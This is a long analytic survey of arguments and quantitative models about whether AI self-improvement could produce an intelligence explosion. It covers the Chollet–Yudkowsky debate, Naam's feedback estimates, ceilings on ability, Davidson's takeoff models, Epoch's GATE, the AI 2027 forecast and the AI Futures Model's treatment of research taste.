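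### Whether there is one quantity to raise

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that minds can't be ranked on a single scale because each is specialised for the problems it faces. In his view, an AI therefore has no single quantity called intelligence to keep increasing. As an example, he said that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems.

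Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). The no-free-lunch theorem counts every possible world equally, including those in which the past is no guide to the future. The real world is far more orderly, so some methods work on a much wider range of problems than others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with programs that predict coin tosses. One always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and wrong for the rest. Another starts at 50% and adjusts after every toss, so it can learn the bias of any coin. A person can learn the bias too, and can also notice when heads and tails alternate, which the second program would miss.

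This answers the appeal to the theorem, but an AI's abilities can still be uneven. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) criticises ranking all minds on one scale, and argues that even the most capable AI may sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. This unevenness makes it hard to say when AI has reached the human level. It is less of an obstacle to a takeoff, which only requires AI to keep getting better at AI research.

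Chollet's second premise is that a mind's surroundings limit what it can achieve more than its brain does. He argued that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, civilization as a whole may build superhuman AI, but a single AI, like a single person, could not build a mind superior to its own. He also argued that minds need feedback from the physical world.

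Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would rule out humans, since even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, yet people have walked on the Moon. All humans have nearly the same brain design, so the differences among them reveal little about what other designs could do. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go without any human games. In three days it played far better than any person, although people had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations.

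Go is a favourable case for Yudkowsky because its rules are exact and a program can play itself any number of times. AI researchers, by contrast, have to run experiments to learn whether an idea works. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel nevertheless thinks AI research resembles the fields in which AI has improved fastest, because AI researchers can also check their results. In a comparison with mathematics quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he says that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

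Chollet expected roughly linear progress rather than an explosion. He argued that science already improves its own tools, yet physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. His earlier essay *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) predicted that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. Stagnation requires something to stop the gains altogether, whereas linear progress requires increasing difficulty to cancel out most of the growth in research capacity.

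In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress had been linear, though he again blamed bureaucracy. He rejected the general claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially, since world GDP has done so. That is a fair counterexample, but it is not evidence for an explosion, because exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. The comparison with science also has a weakness, because better AI software enlarges the AI workforce, whereas a discovery in physics does not produce more physicists.

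Yudkowsky also disputed Chollet's statement that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guessed that AI progress might become 50 times as fast if researchers could think a thousand times as fast, even with ordinary computers, but at most five times as fast if only the computers were sped up a thousandfold. He gave no data for either figure.

### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

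Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is normally an optimist, based his scepticism on data from AI companies. In September, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If the loop behaves like the nuclear reactor in Yudkowsky's comparison, this puts k, the return on each round, between 0.1 and 0.2. An improvement would then lead to further gains worth 10% to 20% of the original in the first round and 1% to 4% in the second. Together, all the later rounds would add only 11% to 25% to the original gain.

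Naam's main evidence is that large increases in AI activity have produced small increases in useful work. OpenAI's use of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, grew 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher grew 1.6-fold, or about 7% for each doubling in tokens. He also argues that developers need ever more resources to maintain the pace of progress. Training and the time models spend thinking both have steeply diminishing returns, and Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its present rate of progress.

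Adding more AI agents may not help much either. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) compared experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. He found that adding agents often gets a job done sooner but quickly stops helping with harder problems. This matters because in most takeoff models, better software provides a larger AI workforce.

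He also thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a given probability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites a projection from benchmark scores that puts the best models' horizon at an 80% chance of success at 26.7 hours in September 2026. This projection is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, which is about 12 minutes.

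Naam's conclusion depends on measurements from partly automated laboratories still holding once AI does all the research. He is right that full automation would not eliminate diminishing returns, but it could make them much weaker. While people still have to direct and check the work, much of the AI's output may be wasted because nobody has time to use it. Counting experiments also ignores their quality, and a shortage of compute could limit their number even if the ideas were excellent. Ord shows that returns over a limited period, whether Naam's weak ones or Chalmers's strong ones, cannot settle whether a process will eventually explode.

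Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but evidence published in November suggests that it was. Smith describes a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report. Smith also summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up while each unit of progress required more resources. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress could speed up even as ideas became harder to find if the resources for AI research grew faster than its difficulty.

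Naam expects AI to improve incredibly quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. But he argues that today's feedback is too weak to turn rapid progress into runaway progress.

### Ceilings

None of these arguments requires a ceiling on ability. Ord describes several places where AI could meet one:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a bad enough position and could not predict every chaotic system.
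- **Resources.** The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a computer than some other design would.
- **Training data.** Developers may be unable to collect enough data on some subjects, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words.
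- **The starting point.** The AI that begins the process may have limitations that stop it sooner.

Some of these ceilings are more permanent than others. Developers could get past the limits of silicon chips or neural networks by inventing replacements, though the search might take a long time. Thorstad notes that transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He allows that new methods may get around such limits, but expects growth to slow while researchers look for them.

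With the damping effect that Ord uses to model a ceiling, the equation for exponential growth becomes:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

A is the AI's ability, k is its growth rate without a ceiling, and K is the ceiling. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K), which falls as the AI nears the ceiling. The table shows how much of k remains, with human ability set at 1.

| AI's ability | Ceiling at 2 | Ceiling at 10 | Ceiling at 1,000 |
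|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 5 | out of reach | 50% | 99.5% |
| 100 | out of reach | out of reach | 90% |
| 500 | out of reach | out of reach | 50% |

With a ceiling at 1,000 times human ability, AI that is five times as capable as people still improves at almost full speed. A high ceiling therefore barely slows the start of a takeoff, even though it strongly influences where the takeoff ends. Explosive growth might be brief and still increase ability enormously. In reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky made a similar point by noting that a supernova's heat is finite but still enough to kill anyone nearby.

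Only a ceiling close to the human level would prevent a takeoff from starting. Chollet suggested that one might exist because a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. He added that people with very high IQs are more prone to certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky replied that the coordination argument would also imply that humans could not be much smarter than chimpanzees. He explained the mental illnesses by saying that any biological system is more likely to break down outside the conditions it evolved for. Ord thinks growing complexity could stop an AI before it reaches an optimal design, but neither he nor Chollet gives evidence that this would happen near the human level. Modellers who include a limit on software therefore have to guess how far away it is.

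AI could also reach a ceiling in some abilities while improving in others. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance may level off on tasks where no such check exists. If AI research depends heavily on abilities that can't be checked this way, self-improvement could stall early, even as models keep getting better at mathematics and programming.

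## The case that difficulty follows a measurable power law

Some forecasters try to measure the difficulty of AI research instead of arguing about the nature of intelligence. They assume that difficulty follows a power law, meaning that β in the law of motion stays constant however far the technology advances. If the assumption holds, they can estimate β from data on past research and use the equation to make a forecast. The researcher Tom Davidson has written or co-written several forecasts of this kind.

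### The last stretch to human level

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, covers the run-up to human-level AI, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Davidson estimated that AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. He gave less attention to the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He expected that step to take less than a year because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and he estimated that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

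He measured the distance between the two points in effective compute and called it the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). His best guess was that AI that can do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can do 20% of them. He thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible.

The evidence for these figures is thin, as Davidson acknowledged. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would take about 90,000 times as much compute. Brain size suggests a much narrower gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120, which he thought was enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times the compute to train.

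The brain comparison extrapolates far beyond any human brain, and it treats ability as a single scale. If AI is much better at some tasks than others, it could take over the first 20% of people's work long before the last 20%. But it is hard to hand over part of a job without reorganising the rest, so AI that can easily take over 20% of the work may be nearly good enough to take over all of it.

Developers cross the gap by raising the effective compute of their largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

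effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The three growth rates add together. Davidson estimated that, from human investment alone, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year later. At those rates, a 10,000-fold gap would take roughly eight years to cross.

A narrower gap shortens takeoff because there is less distance to cover and because developers can cover more of it by putting a larger share of the world's existing chips into one training run. Davidson expected this share to triple each year until it reached a limit. He calculated that a 100-fold gap would take only two or three years to cross, although it is still half as wide as a 10,000-fold gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

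The full model also includes how much AI speeds up research along the way. If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research goes at least 1/(1−x) times as fast. Running many more AIs than the people they replaced speeds it up further, but the tasks people still do limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about that bottleneck, research goes at most 1/(1−x)³ times as fast. Automating half the tasks would therefore make research 2 to 8 times as fast, and automating three quarters would make it 4 to 64 times as fast. With his preferred inputs, including this speedup shortened takeoff from about 12 years to about 5.

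Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He then used his judgment to widen that range to between 0.3 and 20 years, partly to allow for sudden jumps and delays in training and deploying AI.

Some of the inputs quickly became outdated. Davidson assumed that software for training human-level AI became twice as efficient every 2.5 years, an assumption he called conservative. By 2025 he was using six months.

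### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts the effective FLOP gap into a model of the whole economy. Below a certain level of effective compute, AI automates no more tasks than it does today. Above that level, the share it can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. If the gap is 10,000-fold, every tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI automate another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start.

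Software and hardware efficiency each follow a version of the law of motion that uses research spending instead of the number of researchers. In the resulting feedback loop, automation raises economic output, and a planner who maximises people's long-run consumption invests part of that output in chips and research.

The model also sets a ceiling on software efficiency, and a similar one on hardware. It multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency, S, by

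(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

where S₀ is the efficiency at the start and S_max is the ceiling. This slows progress much earlier than the damping effect that Ord uses. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level. After a 32-fold improvement, software is halfway there on a logarithmic scale, so GATE's formula has already halved the growth rate. Under Ord's formula, growth would still be at 97% of its full speed. Two modellers who agree on where the ceiling is can therefore disagree about whether it matters early in a takeoff.

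### When software progress accelerates

If AI does all the research and compute is fixed, the law of motion implies that a software intelligence explosion requires r = λ/β to exceed 1.

1. The amount of research labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency: L = C · A.
2. Putting this into the law of motion gives dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β), which simplifies to δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate: (dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

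Since δ and C are constant, the growth rate varies only with A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. A larger stock of chips raises the growth rate but does not change this threshold.

Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β−λ). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this factor is 0.933, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes one month, infinitely many doublings take about 15 months in total. With the values swapped, the factor is 1.072, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

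These two cases differ less at first than the labels "explosion" and "no explosion" suggest. The first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 7.5 months in the first case and 14 months in the second. The next ten take 3.7 and 28 months, respectively. A value of r slightly below 1 can still produce enormous progress within a couple of years if the first doublings are fast.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β in the second step, rather than for λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when growth accelerates, but their values differ, so a value of r from his paper cannot be used directly in a formula that uses λ/β.

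| λ | β | r = λ/β | Ord's r = 1+λ−β | Change in each doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 7% longer |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 3% shorter |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 | 13% shorter |

The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference λ−β. The first and third rows have the same ratio, yet growth accelerates about half as quickly in the third. If the first doubling takes one month, the series takes about 15 months in the first row and 29 in the third.

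### Estimating r from history

Forecasters can estimate r from the period when people did the research. For software to improve at a steady percentage rate, the growing number of researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of research labour equals β times the growth rate of software efficiency. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research labour

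If the research workforce grew by 20% a year and software efficiency by 24%, r would be about 1.2. Epoch AI describes the same test, in which returns look strong enough to overcome rising difficulty if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

Daniel Eth and Davidson apply this test in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They expect progress to jump as soon as large numbers of AI systems take over the research, and ask whether it would keep accelerating afterward.

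Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly AI software becomes twice as efficient. For training image-recognition systems to a fixed standard, the doubling time was 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For machine translation it was four to six months, and for Go it was four. Language models became twice as efficient to train about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14, but this estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, a figure that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for language models.

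They compared this pace with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. But other researchers' estimates of r vary widely, and the result may not carry over to new kinds of AI. In a survey of computer algorithms in general, nearly half of the families had gained almost no efficiency over several decades, at least on very large problems.

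Eth and Davidson also considered two obstacles that the simple equation leaves out: a fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. They expected both to slow progress but thought AI researchers could find ways around them.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

An estimate of r does not show how large an explosion would be. Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a developer can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute stays fixed from then on, which they describe as a conservative assumption.

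They treat labour and compute for experiments as equally important inputs to research. Since only labour grows, doubling it speeds up research by less than λ alone would suggest: a λ of 0.6 has the effect of 0.3. They call this reduced exponent p. With their median β of 0.25, r is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. The simulation then repeats one calculation, in which each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next by

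2^(p(1/r − 1))

At the median values this factor is 0.966, as in the third row of the table above.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

**Initial speed-up.** In the law of motion with λ = 0.6 and equal weights for labour and compute, a 900-fold increase in labour makes progress about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast adds a factor of 5.5. Davidson and Houlden also used a survey in which five AI researchers estimated how much faster overall progress would become. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged about 5, which implies that software progress would be about 10 times as fast if software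 accounts for half of all progress. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because less capable AI would already have made some of the easy improvements. They assume that software currently doubles in usefulness every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days.

**Returns to research.** The median r of 1.2 is the result of a chain of adjustments to one measurement, the training efficiency of image-recognition software:

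| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Measured for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Doubled, because more efficient training also makes AI smarter | 2.8 |
| Raised for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Lowered because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lowered because researchers no longer get larger machines, each with easy gains of its own | 1.7 |
| Lowered because returns will have worsened by the time AI does all the research | 1.2 |

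Several of these steps could each alone determine the outcome. Without the doubling in the second row, the calculation gives an r of about 0.6 and progress slows down. The doubling is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. As a check, Davidson and Houlden made a separate estimate that counts only the efficiency of running AI. It gave an r of 1 to 2, but it leaves out the three reductions at the bottom of the table.

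**Distance to the limits.** Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate all AI research takes about 10^28 operations to train, and that a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. AI could then become 10,000 times more efficient (plausibly 100 to a million) before it matches human learning. They then estimate how far the best possible learner could surpass a human. People take in very little data for the size of their brains, which might leave room for a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and better learning algorithms another 3 to 30. With some smaller gains included, the total is between 10^4 and 10^14. They cut the upper figure to 10^10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

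Effective compute for training AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the full range of 10^6 to 10^16 corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. The largest well-supported gain in training efficiency cited is far smaller, a hundredfold over three years for models at the level of GPT-2.

In the simulation, r drops by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, and it reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating when r falls below 1. If r starts at 1.2, this happens a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in doublings. At the median distance, software has by then become about 70 times as efficient. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for 72% of the way.

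Over large improvements in software, this assumption replaces the power law. Because p stays fixed while r falls, β must rise, and difficulty grows faster than it would under any constant β. Davidson and Houlden say that returns might worsen much sooner, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. Data on past research cannot show which will happen, because it covers only the beginning of the curve.

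### What the simulation found

The results are in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, counting both software and compute. The advance from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took three years, and the advance from ChatGPT to o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, took another three. Because software accounts for only half of that progress, a simulation that holds compute fixed needs six years' worth of software gains to match three years of overall progress.

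Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing at least ten. They think compressing thirty years into one would require a major new approach to AI or room for software to improve by a factor of about 10^30. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of compressing at least ten years into one rises to 32%. They attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant limits they assumed for the earlier starting date.

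To see how much of this comes from the power law, we can compare it with a case where the pace of software progress jumps by the initial speed-up and then stays constant. In that case, a sixfold jump is enough for three years of progress in one year, and a twentyfold jump is enough for ten. The simulation draws the speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32, so the chance of each is easy to calculate.

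| Compressed progress | Simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year the two columns are almost the same, because runs that accelerate roughly balance runs that slow down. The headline figures therefore depend mainly on the initial speed-up, which is based largely on surveys and guesses. The feedback loop matters much more over four months, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress and makes ten years' progress possible.

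In a public exchange with Davidson, one critic objected that the model was far more elaborate than the evidence for its inputs justified. The critic asked why better learning algorithms should be worth a factor of 3 to 30, and not 300 or 3 million, when known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The critic also feared that casual readers would see the equations and probabilities and assume that somebody had measured the inputs.

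Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper repeatedly warns against trusting the exact numbers. He conceded that the estimate of the limits was especially speculative. It came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess and having others review the guesses. He still thought writing the assumptions down was better than leaving them out, because readers can change an input and see how the results change.

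The objection is correct about the inputs, and it also applies to r. The simulation gives a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates at first, but this follows from drawing r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, since 58% of that range lies above 1. A bad guess affects some results more than others. When another reader suggested that the limits might be further away, Davidson raised the upper bound on gains beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of three years' progress hardly changed.

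## The case that research judgement decides the pace

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into extra researchers working in parallel. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, argues that the quality of the researchers matters more than their number. Once a company has far more AI researchers than its chips can run experiments for, it expects progress to depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. *TastyBench*, which tries to measure this skill in language models, calls taste a "compute efficiency multiplier". Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month and learns something useful from 5 of them. If better taste raises that number to 20, research goes four times as fast on the same chips.

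### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain that figure in *Takeoff Forecast*. They split the route into milestones and estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each to the next without AI assistance or more computing power for training. They then divided those times by how much they expected AI to speed up the work.

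| Milestone | Ability | Speed-up of software research | Human-only years to next milestone | Forecast years to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5 times | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | 25 times | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human AI researcher | 250 times | 95 | 0.16 |
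| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | – |

The speed-up grows between one milestone and the next. Nineteen years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times the human pace and less than one month at 250 times. With the speed-up rising smoothly from 25 to 250, the work takes a little under four months.

In this forecast, each stage takes about five times as much human research as the one before. Takeoff still accelerates because the speed-up grows five- to tenfold per stage.

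Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years by first supposing that humanity would have put about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, into AI software by the time AI matched the median researcher at a leading company. They guessed that people would need another 5 years to raise AI to the level of the best researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. They placed the superintelligent researcher twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, measured in doublings of skill. The total therefore has to be multiplied by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about 19 years.

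If the first gap took 10 years instead of 5, the same method would give 60 years for the next stage instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought anything from 1 to 25 years was plausible for the first gap, so their 80% range was 2.3 to 380 years for the next stage and 2.4 to a million years for the last.

The speed-ups also depend on guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because experiments would still take time and people would still have to choose them. For the superhuman researcher, they first multiplied together the effects of the different ways it could help. This gave a speed-up of 417 times, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two calculations based on surveys gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both include the same guess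 that bringing every researcher up to the level of the best would make research 2.5 times as fast.

Beyond that point, the forecast depends on one small survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best researcher there, compared with the median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, or 3.25 times from better research taste alone. Applying the 3.25 gain twice multiplies the speed-up by about 10, from 25 to 250.

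These assumptions imply an r of about 4, far above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that efficiency data understate progress because they measure how little computing power new software needs to match an old AI, not how much the old software would need to match a new AI. They gave the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best programs. Davidson and Houlden had doubled their estimate of r to allow for this. The example is a good reason to think doubling may be too little, but it does not show what the right factor is.

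Critics also objected to the largest speed-ups. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody can accelerate limit the speed of the whole. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion, applies this to AI research and argues that if AI gives little help with activities that make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that an AI with better taste could choose experiments several times as valuable, which would multiply progress even if each experiment took as long as before. The reply is sound, but any speed-up beyond the limit then depends on how far taste can improve.

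They guessed that an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times as good as the best people at selecting experiments. They saw no sharply diminishing returns at the top of the human range, and no reason why the best person alive should be close to the maximum. This supports some room for improvement, but hardly a figure of 1,000. They compared themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

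Professional forecasters they consulted expected a slower takeoff, with combined estimates of 0.55 years for the first stage and one year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the authors' own forecast. The match between the forecast and the scenario is not independent evidence either. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that the forecast helped space out the milestones but mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Making the scenario's takeoff twice as fast or slow would have taken a lot of rewriting.

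### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this forecast with a model that runs from the present day to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives an overview. Three equations connect the main quantities:

E = C · S

R = T · X

dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

- E is effective compute, C is training compute and S is software efficiency.
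- R is research effort, the product of research taste, T, and experiment throughput, X, which measures how much experimental work the company gets done.
- β is the idea-difficulty parameter. The third equation is the law of motion with research effort in place of L^λ.

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments:

X = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and α sets the weight of compute. The exponent ρ determines how well one can replace the other. At the central estimate of −0.155, they are partial substitutes, so even unlimited coding labour could speed up research by only a finite factor. The modellers' 90% range for that factor is 2 to 201.

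When software improves, effective compute rises, AI automates more of the coding, and its research taste gets better. These changes increase research effort, which improves the software further. The loop passes through three stages.

**Automating coding.** AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks until it becomes an Automated Coder, meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December version used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take, and the modellers later added other methods. Adding coders brings diminishing returns, with a λ of about 0.5.

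After coding is automated, people still choose the experiments. In the model, AI replaces each researcher whose taste, or judgement about which experiments to run, is worse than its own. The company's overall taste is the average across AI and the remaining researchers. This average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on AI's judgement. An average may be the wrong measure, because a few excellent people can set the direction for a whole laboratory. The modellers planned to try an alternative but ran out of time.

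The self-improvement stage begins with a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher's research taste and makes human researchers obsolete. AI then improves its own taste until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Extra coding ability matters less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

A model that does not represent research taste separately is limited in what it can forecast about takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate taste from software engineering, so METR offers its model only as a forecast of when AI will automate research. METR warns that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient.

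### People as a measuring stick

The AI Futures Model measures taste by the differences among human researchers. It sets the median researcher's taste at 1, and Lifland's central estimate for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7. That researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

The model extends the same scale beyond the best humans. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. This puts it 9.3 standard deviations above the median, with a taste of 3.7³, or about 51. At virtually all cognitive tasks, artificial superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

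Differences among human researchers are evidence about the benefit of better research taste. If a company's best researchers get several times as much out of an experiment as its median researchers, an AI that makes the same improvement should bring a similar benefit. But we can learn almost nothing from these differences about how hard it is to make an AI improve that much. The best researchers did not become better by using hundreds of times as much compute as their colleagues, and their brains are about the same size.

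A separate input, the taste slope, sets how many standard deviations of research taste AI gains as effective compute grows. The modellers estimated it from how quickly AI had crossed the human range in other tasks. With Lifland's central values, an AI at the level of the median researcher needs about 200 times as much effective compute to match the best researcher. It then needs roughly another 40,000 times as much to become a superintelligent researcher.

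The second figure depends on the assumption that a standard deviation of improvement is as hard to gain above the human range as within it. Chess programs improved steadily past the human level, which gives this assumption some support. But AI crossed the human range far faster in some tasks than in others, so its past progress is a poor guide to how fast research taste will improve.

The scale used to measure ability matters too. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research compared two scales in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. On a rank-order scale, ten times as much effective compute might move an AI from one-in-1,000 ability to one-in-20,000 ability. On a scale of standard deviations, the same increase might add about 1.2, with "huge error bars". The rank-order rule predicts smaller and smaller gains beyond the human range. Moving from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000 adds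 0.8 standard deviations, but moving from one in a billion to one in 20 billion adds only 0.5.

Redwood Research preferred standard deviations because it considered rank order too cautious at the top of the human range and beyond. The AI Futures Model also uses standard deviations, and its December values imply about 1.35 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. The two groups' similar guesses mildly support the number, but neither group could measure what happens far above the best humans.

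The value of extreme taste is just as uncertain. In a survey with 12 responses, each standard deviation of taste was worth about as much near the top of the human range as across the upper half of it, which supports the 1.5-fold rule for people. But in a normal distribution, only about one person in 10^20 would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median, and far fewer than 10^20 people have ever lived. Nobody knows whether such a mind would choose experiments 51 times as well as the median researcher.

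The threshold for a superintelligent researcher also depends on how selectively a company hires. If it hires so selectively that its best researchers are only twice as good as its median ones, an AI needs four times the taste of the best to qualify. If the best are 3.7 times as good, it needs about 14 times. Forecast dates for this milestone are comparable only if they are based on the same group of people.

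Finally, taste may depend on experience as well as general ability. Researchers learn which experiments are promising by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and some of that knowledge becomes obsolete as the field moves on. If AI has to learn in the same way, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow how fast its taste improves as well as how fast it can test ideas. This effect is missing from the model, which assumes that taste depends only on effective compute.

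### The taste-only singularity

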